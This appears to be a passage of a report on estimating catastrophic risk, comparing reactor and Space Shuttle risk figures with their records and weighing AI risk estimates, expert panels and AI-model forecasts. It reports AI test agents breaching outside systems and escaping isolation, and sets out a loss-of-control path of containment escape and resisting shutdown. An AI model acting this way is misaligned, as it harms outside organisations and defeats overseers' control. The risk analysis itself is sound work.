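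Publishing the numbers also lets others find mistakes. Murray and colleagues estimate in three ways how many attacks a gang attempts in a year. They get 150 from the working time attacks take, 400 from the income a gang would need to keep going, and 350 from records of past attacks. The last estimate uses three or four successes a year per person, ten people in a gang, and a 10% chance that an attack succeeds. But some of the records count attacks per affiliate, and elsewhere in the paper "affiliate" means a whole gang. If the three or four successes are per gang, the estimate falls to 35. If they are per person, but the chance of success is the paper's own 6.4%, it rises to about 550.

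Murray and colleagues chose 200 based mostly on the estimate from working time, so this may not change their conclusion much. But a reader can see the problem, work out its size, and tell them which assumption to check.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

All of these models involve human attackers. Researchers can ask how many attackers there are, what they want and how much time they have, and can estimate what they would do without AI. Researchers also have records of thousands of ransomware attacks.

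Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the people responsible for it, has no such baseline, since without AI the risk is zero. Murray and colleagues have a similar problem with attacks that nobody currently attempts. With no existing attackers, an expert can't say that AI will double their number and has to propose a figure without a starting point. For loss of control, it is also unclear what would count as an attempt by a model that holds millions of conversations a day. Test scores are less reliable too, because a misaligned model might behave well when it recognises a test, whereas a criminal gang has reason to get the best performance out of its AI.

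Researchers can count some real events, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but they would still have to judge how often such incidents could grow into a catastrophe. SaferAI is also working on loss of control, using a more qualitative approach.

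## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: risk figures and the record

Nuclear engineers once wanted to know the probability of a disaster that had never happened, as AI researchers now do with loss of control. In 1957, a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, suggested that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the Commission polled experts and called the probability "exceedingly low", around 1 in a million per reactor per year. The Commission also admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

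The US nuclear regulator later published a calculated risk figure for reactors, and NASA managers had one for the Space Shuttle. Both industries have since had disasters, so anyone can compare the figures with the record.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the Commission started a full calculation under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took 60 people three years. By then a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over, and it published the report as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

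Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and traces it back to faults in pumps and valves and to operators' mistakes. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling fails in 1% of those cases. The risk of the core melting this way is then 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. But if 2% of bursts also flood the cooling pumps, the cooling fails in about 3% of cases and the risk triples.

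The team added up the risks from many such routes and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors the US expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. It put the yearly chance of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people at 1 in a million for all 100 reactors, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. It left others to judge whether these risks were acceptable.

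Because the estimate specified the event, the period, the type of reactor and the margin of error, critics could attack each part of it. In 1977, the NRC appointed a review group of seven, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given too little credit to operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which raised the estimate. It had handled failures with a common cause badly and might have missed some kinds of accident, which lowered it. The reviewers couldn't tell which errors were larger, but they were certain that the study "greatly understated" its uncertainty. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the estimate might be right but that there was no way to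 measure whether it was.

Consultants for the nuclear industry agreed that the error could be that large but disagreed about its direction. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and its margin of error too small by a factor of 13.

So the charge of false precision was justified, but the reviewers called the method of calculating risk sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They objected mainly to how Rasmussen's team had applied and presented it, above all in the executive summary, which most politicians and members of the public read instead of the full report. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary.

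### Three Mile Island and the count since

In March 1979, about six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for not reflecting these findings in its research and regulation. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though nobody knew whether its estimate of the total risk was right.

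But the team had not foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) explains that the main cause was inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, a factor the team had left out when it estimated how often emergency cooling would fail.

In 1986, the NRC set goals for how much risk it would tolerate. For people living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and the NRC set a similar limit for cancer. Rasmussen's team had put an American's yearly chance of accidental death at 1 in 1,600, so the first limit comes to about 1 in 1.6 million a year. The NRC also proposed that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It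 has never treated such figures as enough on their own, and in a fact sheet it describes its approach as a combination of calculated probabilities and engineering judgement.

By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues calculate a rate of 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000. If the 1975 estimate had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. The estimate was probably too low, although a factor of four is within the margin that Rasmussen's team gave.

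The result also depends on what one counts. The study did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet design, and the US has had one meltdown. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an 18% chance of at least one meltdown in 40 years, so one is not surprising. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, and counting cores rather than accidents raises the worldwide rate to 1 in 3,000. The first two accidents also happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times what Rasmussen's team estimated.

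Benjamin and colleagues also point out that only Fukushima came from a risk analysts already knew about. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the 1975 estimate. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but people who live near a reactor are also exposed to the accidents the analysts left out. Anthropic's formula has a separate term for harm from pathways not on its list. The company rates this term "low", but risks of that kind caused two of the three nuclear accidents.

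### The Shuttle: 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100?

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its seven astronauts. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

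Richard Feynman contrasted NASA management's estimate of the Shuttle's risk with the record of earlier rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or 1 in 25. He thought that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities, although the engineers themselves put the risk of failure at 1 in 100.

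NASA's distrust of such numbers went back to the Moon programme. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, a contractor had put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at under 5%. NASA then landed astronauts in six of seven attempts and brought every crew home, so the estimate was almost certainly far too pessimistic. A bad estimate can mislead people about the risk and also make them distrust other estimates.

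Accounts differ on what NASA's official Shuttle figure was. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA director giving it as 1 in 10,000, and reports that a consultancy's study right after the accident found 1 in 78. Benjamin and colleagues list other forecasts, including the Wiggins and Weatherwax analyses in the table below. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68 missions.

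| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses to expect in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management, as Feynman reported it | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| NASA engineers | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Consultancy, after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| Actual losses | | 2 |

If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about 1 in a million. The first loss, Challenger, was already strong evidence against that figure. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% at the engineers' figure and 1 in 4,000 at the managers', almost 900 times lower.

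The engineers also seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk at different stages of the programme. The risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, and fell significantly only after accidents had revealed the main dangers. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce her figure for the first flight, 1 in 12. A press report copied on collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. These figures come from a model built after the accidents. At 1 in 10, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident, though it may have been that lucky.

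Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed calculation just before the Challenger accident, using only what people knew then, would have put the risk at about a fifth of its real level. The managers' figure was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Benjamin and colleagues also show that risk can rise unexpectedly. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris struck the spacecraft and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

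In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame much of the optimism in later Shuttle studies on their omission of human causes. Most launch failures they examined came from human mistakes such as insufficient testing. A similar mistake, a wrongly applied software setting, caused the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters.

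### Why waiting can hardly check an estimate

The calculation that gave 63% for three years without an AI-caused catastrophe works for a record of any length without a catastrophe. After *n* years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly chance *p* is the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

When Rasmussen's team made its estimate, commercial reactors of the type it studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. At 95% confidence, that record ruled out only risks above 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor per year, which is 300 times the team's estimate. Similarly, NASA's 24 safe flights before Challenger ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight. To confirm the NRC's goal of less than one large release in a million reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 30,000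 years without one.

One hundred reactors running at the same time complete 3,000 reactor-years in 30 years. For a catastrophe that would affect the whole world, each calendar year adds only one year to the record, so it would take 3,000 years to build the record needed to support a figure of 1 in 1,000 a year.

A few years without a catastrophe also do little to show which of two estimates is better. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% under the lower estimate and 59% under the higher one, a ratio of only 1.7 to 1. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally plausible would, after those five years, give the lower one a probability of 63%. The ratio would take about 29 years without a catastrophe to reach 20 to 1. Reaching the same ratio in favour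 of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 would take more than 3,000 years.

Critics are therefore right that nobody can check a small estimate of catastrophic risk by waiting. A disaster can quickly discredit an estimate that is too low, as Challenger did, but only after the harm has happened. The same objection applies to "very low", however, which is also a claim about how often a catastrophe would happen, only a vaguer one.

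People can sometimes judge probabilities well without a theory of what produces them. Lewis and colleagues give the example of horse racing, where betting odds match the results closely over the long run. But bettors see thousands of races, and forecasters can build up a similar record on common events but not on catastrophes.

### Counting parts and near misses

Engineers can check the parts of an estimate much sooner than the whole. If a pump fails to start in 5 of 1,000 tests, its true failure rate is probably between 0.2% and 1.2%. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC generally avoid calculating absolute probabilities for systems without enough such data. For those systems, they wanted the NRC to use the method to find possible accident sequences and set limits, and to state what it did not know.

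Whole sequences are harder to check, because the parts may fail together. One aid is to study precursors, which are lesser events that share part of the chain leading to a catastrophe and happen often enough to count. After the Lewis review, the NRC set up an accident precursor programme to study actual incidents at reactors. Its staff take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the core. They classify an incident as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

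In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. Nothing had leaked through the hole, but the NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

In an invented example, 100 reactors have ten incidents in a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. The chances add up to 1 in 100 for 100 reactor-years, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The estimate is rough because someone has to judge how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. But it needs only one year of data, while a record without meltdowns would have to cover about 30,000 reactor-years, or 300 years for these 100 reactors, to support the same figure.

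Feynman reasoned similarly about the Shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied at least a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission. NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000.

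NASA also had a precursor of the accident itself. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of a seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials treated the erosion as evidence of safety and claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

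### The 2026 incidents as precursors

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed breaches that had affected three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. These breaches contributed to its higher risk rating.

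These incidents are precursors mainly to loss of control. One path to such a catastrophe has five steps:

- An AI system acts beyond what its developer has authorised.
- It gets past the barriers meant to contain it.
- Nobody notices in time.
- It keeps its access when people try to stop it.
- The damage grows to a catastrophic scale.

The first two steps happened at both companies. Part of the third also happened at OpenAI, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The incident is therefore good evidence of weak containment and monitoring, but much weaker evidence that the models were seeking power. It provides little evidence about biological attacks, which depend on human attackers.

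Turning such incidents into a rate requires knowing the exposure, the number of runs in which one could have happened. Three breaches in 1,000 test runs would be a rate of 3 in 1,000, and three in a million runs would be a rate a thousand times lower. The runs also have to be comparable. If only 500 of the million runs had internet access and all three breaches came from those, the rate for a model with internet access is 6 in 1,000.

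The incident with the 700 agents at OpenAI is also hard to turn into a rate. In that test, 58% of the agents joined the attack, but it was a single incident, perhaps in thousands of tests. The agents exchanged messages, so they were not independent, and the 58% is a poor guide to how often the next test will go wrong. Developers also have to look for incidents to count them. In June, Anthropic knew of none of its breaches because it had not yet searched its old records.

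Suppose a developer performs a million comparable runs a year, three in a million lead to a breach, and 1 in 10,000 breaches grows into a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 3 × 1/10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. The developer can count the runs and, if it searches carefully, the breaches. The chance that a breach becomes a catastrophe is a judgement, and experience limits it only weakly. After ten breaches without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on that chance is still 26%. But the developer could publish the number of runs and the breach rate now, and readers could see whether the rate fell after the developer improved its safeguards.

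### Where reactors are a poor guide

A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, so its failures in one decade help estimate its risk in the next. AI companies replace their best models within months. A breach rate measured on one model may be wrong for its successor, which may be more capable or harder to monitor. The Shuttle is a closer comparison because redesigns changed its risk several times, but NASA had years between those changes to learn from each version.

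Nuclear engineers also understood the physics. NRC could argue that a large release of radioactivity was possible only if the fuel melted, which limited the kinds of accident that Rasmussen's team had to consider. Even so, the team left out what went wrong at Three Mile Island. AI researchers know of no single event that must occur in every catastrophe, so their lists of pathways are probably less complete. An AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a pump fails at the same rate whether or not an engineer is watching.

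American reactor operators must report safety incidents to the NRC, which analyses them using a common method. It can therefore compare plants, and it knows how many reactor-years its figures cover. AI developers mostly investigate their own models and decide for themselves how many runs to disclose. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, they judge the safety of a technology they also promote. NASA's managers were in a similar position with the Shuttle, and their estimate of the risk was a thousand times lower than their engineers'.

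## Staff estimates, expert surveys and forecasting panels

Some people at AI companies give risk estimates that sound much worse than their employer's verdict, just as NASA's engineers thought the Shuttle far more dangerous than their managers did. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, wrote on X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he posted this after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Less than four weeks earlier, Anthropic had rated the misalignment risk from its models "low".

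### Why "low" and "more than 10%" can both be right

Like Greenblatt's 2%, Hubinger's figure covers far more than Anthropic's verdict. It includes everything that all developers build over ten years, while the verdict covers only the models Anthropic already has. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and saw the danger in future systems that could improve themselves and escape human control. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that surpasses the most capable people) and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

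A 10% risk over ten years can start very small. If the yearly chance doubled each year, it would be about 1 in 10,000 in the first year and about 1 in 20 in the tenth. If Anthropic's models accounted for a quarter of the first year's risk, their share would be about 1 in 40,000, which many people would call low. But if the yearly chance stayed constant, it would be about 1 in 95, and Anthropic's share would be about 1 in 380. It would be strange to call a 1 in 380 chance of killing everyone "low", especially as Anthropic's rating is also meant to cover lesser catastrophes.

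So whether the two statements agree depends on how steeply the risk rises, and neither Anthropic nor Hubinger has published that. It is also unclear how many of his colleagues share his estimate. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* says the figure is his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. He used "we" only for the claim that AI *could* kill everyone. Staff who volunteer a number on social media may be more worried than those who don't, or just more willing to talk.

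Even a figure with a clear event and deadline can change when others report it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade" in the summary above the article, but as "within the next decade" in the article itself. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 2.4% a year, more than twice the yearly risk that Hubinger's figure implies.

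### What became of Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a less definite figure in September 2025. When a conference interviewer asked him how likely AI was to end in disaster, he said there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly", without specifying an event or a deadline.

Sources have described the outcome in Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate differently. TechRadar, in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, called it a "society-ending disaster". A year later, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gave his estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Two days after that, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI models predict events, wrote in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that he had estimated a 25% chance of "human extinction" within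 the next few decades.

If Amodei thinks that one in five of the outcomes he would call "really, really bad" are extinction, his figure for extinction would be 5%, not 25%. The institute used the 25% to show that forecasts "vary wildly", and compared it with an expert panel's 2% for a catastrophe by 2050. Some of that variation comes from comparing answers to different questions. If professional forecasters can make this mistake, a developer that published a bare percentage should expect journalists, politicians and opposing lawyers to make it too.

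The same problem affects most estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Scribner explains that some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Scribner lists estimates from about 20% (Elon Musk) to 99.99% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has estimated 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

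Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague experts by making them predict something measurable by a fixed date, then waiting for the result. Amodei's estimate fails this test. Hubinger's formally passes, but if the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to score it.

### Two panels, seventy times apart

Panels can fix the event and the date for everyone, but two panels have still produced very different figures.

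Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed specialists in AI risk for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The top-ranked risk was "dangerous capabilities", AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons development that could cause mass harm. On average, experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5%.

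*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to collect precise forecasts about AI every month. In the institute's survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

| | MIT study | Forecasting Research Institute |
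|---|---|---|
| Experts | 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, each rating only risks they knew about | Panel set up with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy |
| Survey dates | September to November 2025, in three rounds | 19 May to 10 June 2026 |
| Event | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
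| Assumption | Nobody takes new measures against AI risk | None for the main figure |
| Published figure | Average of the experts' answers | Median answer |
| Chance by 2030 | 21.5% for the top-ranked risk | 0.3% |

The MIT figure is about seventy times the institute's. The biggest difference between the two estimates is the event each one covers. The institute's threshold is the death of ten per cent of humanity, about 800 million people. MIT's threshold for deaths is 800 times lower, and financial losses alone can meet its definition.

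The answers from the institute's panel hint at how much the definition of a catastrophe affects the estimate. The institute also asked about an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. That implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031, about fifty times the panel's 0.3% for the larger catastrophe. This is only a rough measure of the effect, because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than MIT's million, and MIT also counts damage to things like privacy and democracy. But the two definitions share the $100 billion threshold, and similar experts seem to give double-digit probabilities for events of that kind.

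The other differences matter less:

- The assumption about safeguards accounts for slightly less than a factor of two. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures against AI risk, the 21.5% fell to 12%.
- MIT published an average, which a few very high answers can pull far above the median, as they did in SaferAI's ransomware study.
- MIT's sample may have been more worried. Only 163 of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly completed the survey, others nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such volunteers may be unusually concerned.

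The choice of respondents can change an estimate much more than it probably did here. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, concerned experts gave a median of 20% and sceptical forecasters 0.12% on the same question. The institute had picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap reflects the extremes of opinion.

If the sample and the use of an average each doubled the MIT figure, which is a guess, then together with the safeguards they would explain about a sevenfold difference. A threshold 800 times lower seems easily enough to account for the remaining tenfold. The two panels' underlying views may therefore differ very little, but confirming that would require asking one panel the other's question.

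Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the 24 risks into one total, since they overlap. Experts gave eighteen of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and if those were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, nevertheless compares the 10% figures with nuclear power and aviation, where he says people would treat such risks as intolerable. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because engineers in those industries can draw on test data and accident records, while the MIT figures are opinions about catastrophes defined to include financial losses.

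Still, readers can analyze the seventyfold gap only because both groups published the event, the date and the method. They can't analyze the difference between Anthropic's "low" and OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" in the same way.

### Forecasts by AI models

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that shows AI models' forecasts of catastrophes. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, with no more than one from each model family. Each model makes its own forecasts for dates from six months ahead to 2100, and the institute publishes these along with their median.

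The table shows the first results, for the death of at least 10% of humanity, next to the median answers of the human experts.

| Cause and forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to the AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI, according to human experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause, according to the AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause, according to human experts | not given | 4.2% | 10% |

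AIRO's four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. Neither company publishes a probability of catastrophe, but their models will produce one on request. The companies' training may also affect what the models forecast about AI, which would make AIRO less useful as an independent check on the companies.

Changing one forecast can shift a median of four considerably. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two must therefore average 6%, and neither can be below 4.5%. If the institute replaced either of them with a model that agreed with Opus 5, the published figure would fall below 5% even if nothing in the world had changed. Harford, writing twelve days after the launch, gave the figure as "less than 5 per cent". Such a replacement might explain the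 difference, though he could also have misread the site.

The case for trusting these forecasts rests on how forecasters did on other questions. The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares forecasts with what later happened, and in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on it. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09.

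Such a record shows real skill at ordinary questions that resolve quickly. AIRO's headline questions differ from these in several ways, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why the differences matter:

- They are long-range, and researchers have little evidence about forecasts decades ahead, even from humans.
- Some are conditional. AIRO reports, for example, that its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42 if AI progress over the next six months is faster than expected. When the institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.
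- They depend on AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year.

AIRO also forecasts smaller events, such as AI incidents that do harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees this as an advantage because smaller losses can be precursors of larger ones.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that governments should not use figures like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

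People usually estimate a risk by counting similar cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Forecasters have suggested reference classes for AI, including the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

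A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can estimate how often impacts that large occur. They do this by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts, using their understanding of how frequency falls with size. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how governments respond to it, and there is no comparable theory of either.

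That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few had changed their minds.

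Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether to trust their estimate of extinction risk, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and partly because exaggerating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse using one common score, and about a trillion using the Brier score, because her errors are tiny and affect only 1% of the questions, while luck affects every score.

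These huge numbers depend on the two forecasters answering different questions, so that one may have had luckier ones. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a tester can also choose questions about rare events. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for each of 2,000 questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. She has predicted twenty events, but only about ten will happen. If 1% were right for every question, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would be only about 1%. A few thousand questions could therefore expose her habit of saying 1%.

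Their objection about similarity is stronger. A forecaster who did well on 2,000 questions about bank failures and volcanic eruptions would have shown that she does not exaggerate rare risks in general, but not that she understands AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is terrifyingly powerful are more likely to work on it, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about human extinction. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a zero chance to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

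Their objection, however, is to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of figures that nobody can justify to the people affected. They accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions, and they approve of forecasting AI's economic effects and its progress on tests. Narayanan co-wrote the founding paper of the institute's expert panel, which began with questions such as how much electricity AI will use. They ask that any forecast come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it. Hubinger and Amodei gave figures without such an account, while Anthropic's risk reports contain hundreds of pages of evidence but no figure.

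### Why some people want the numbers anyway

One reply is that any policy assumes something about the probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, since 0.001 × 0.1 × $100 trillion is $10 billion. A government that rejects the rule because the risk is "speculative" is acting as if the chance were below 0.1%, even if it never states a number.

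Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This works for cheap measures with other benefits, but policymakers must still decide whether to adopt an expensive measure that is useful only if the risk is high. A reader similarly asked in the comments under their essay whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. The calculation requires only a judgement about whether the risk is above or below 0.1%, not an exact probability, and people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may still agree about that.

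Anthropic could likewise publish the highest level of risk at which its activities would still pass its cost-benefit test, without having to settle on a single estimate.

The other main reply is that people can track and correct a stated figure. Between mid-December 2021 and 11 February 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus raised their estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine from 34% to 70%, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began thirteen days later. Someone who had only called an invasion "possible" could have used the same word throughout.

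Tracking a forecast works only if the forecaster has defined the event tightly, but a tight definition can leave out what people care about. In mid-2026, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Forecasters can at least agree that it didn't count, even if the question now looks too narrow.

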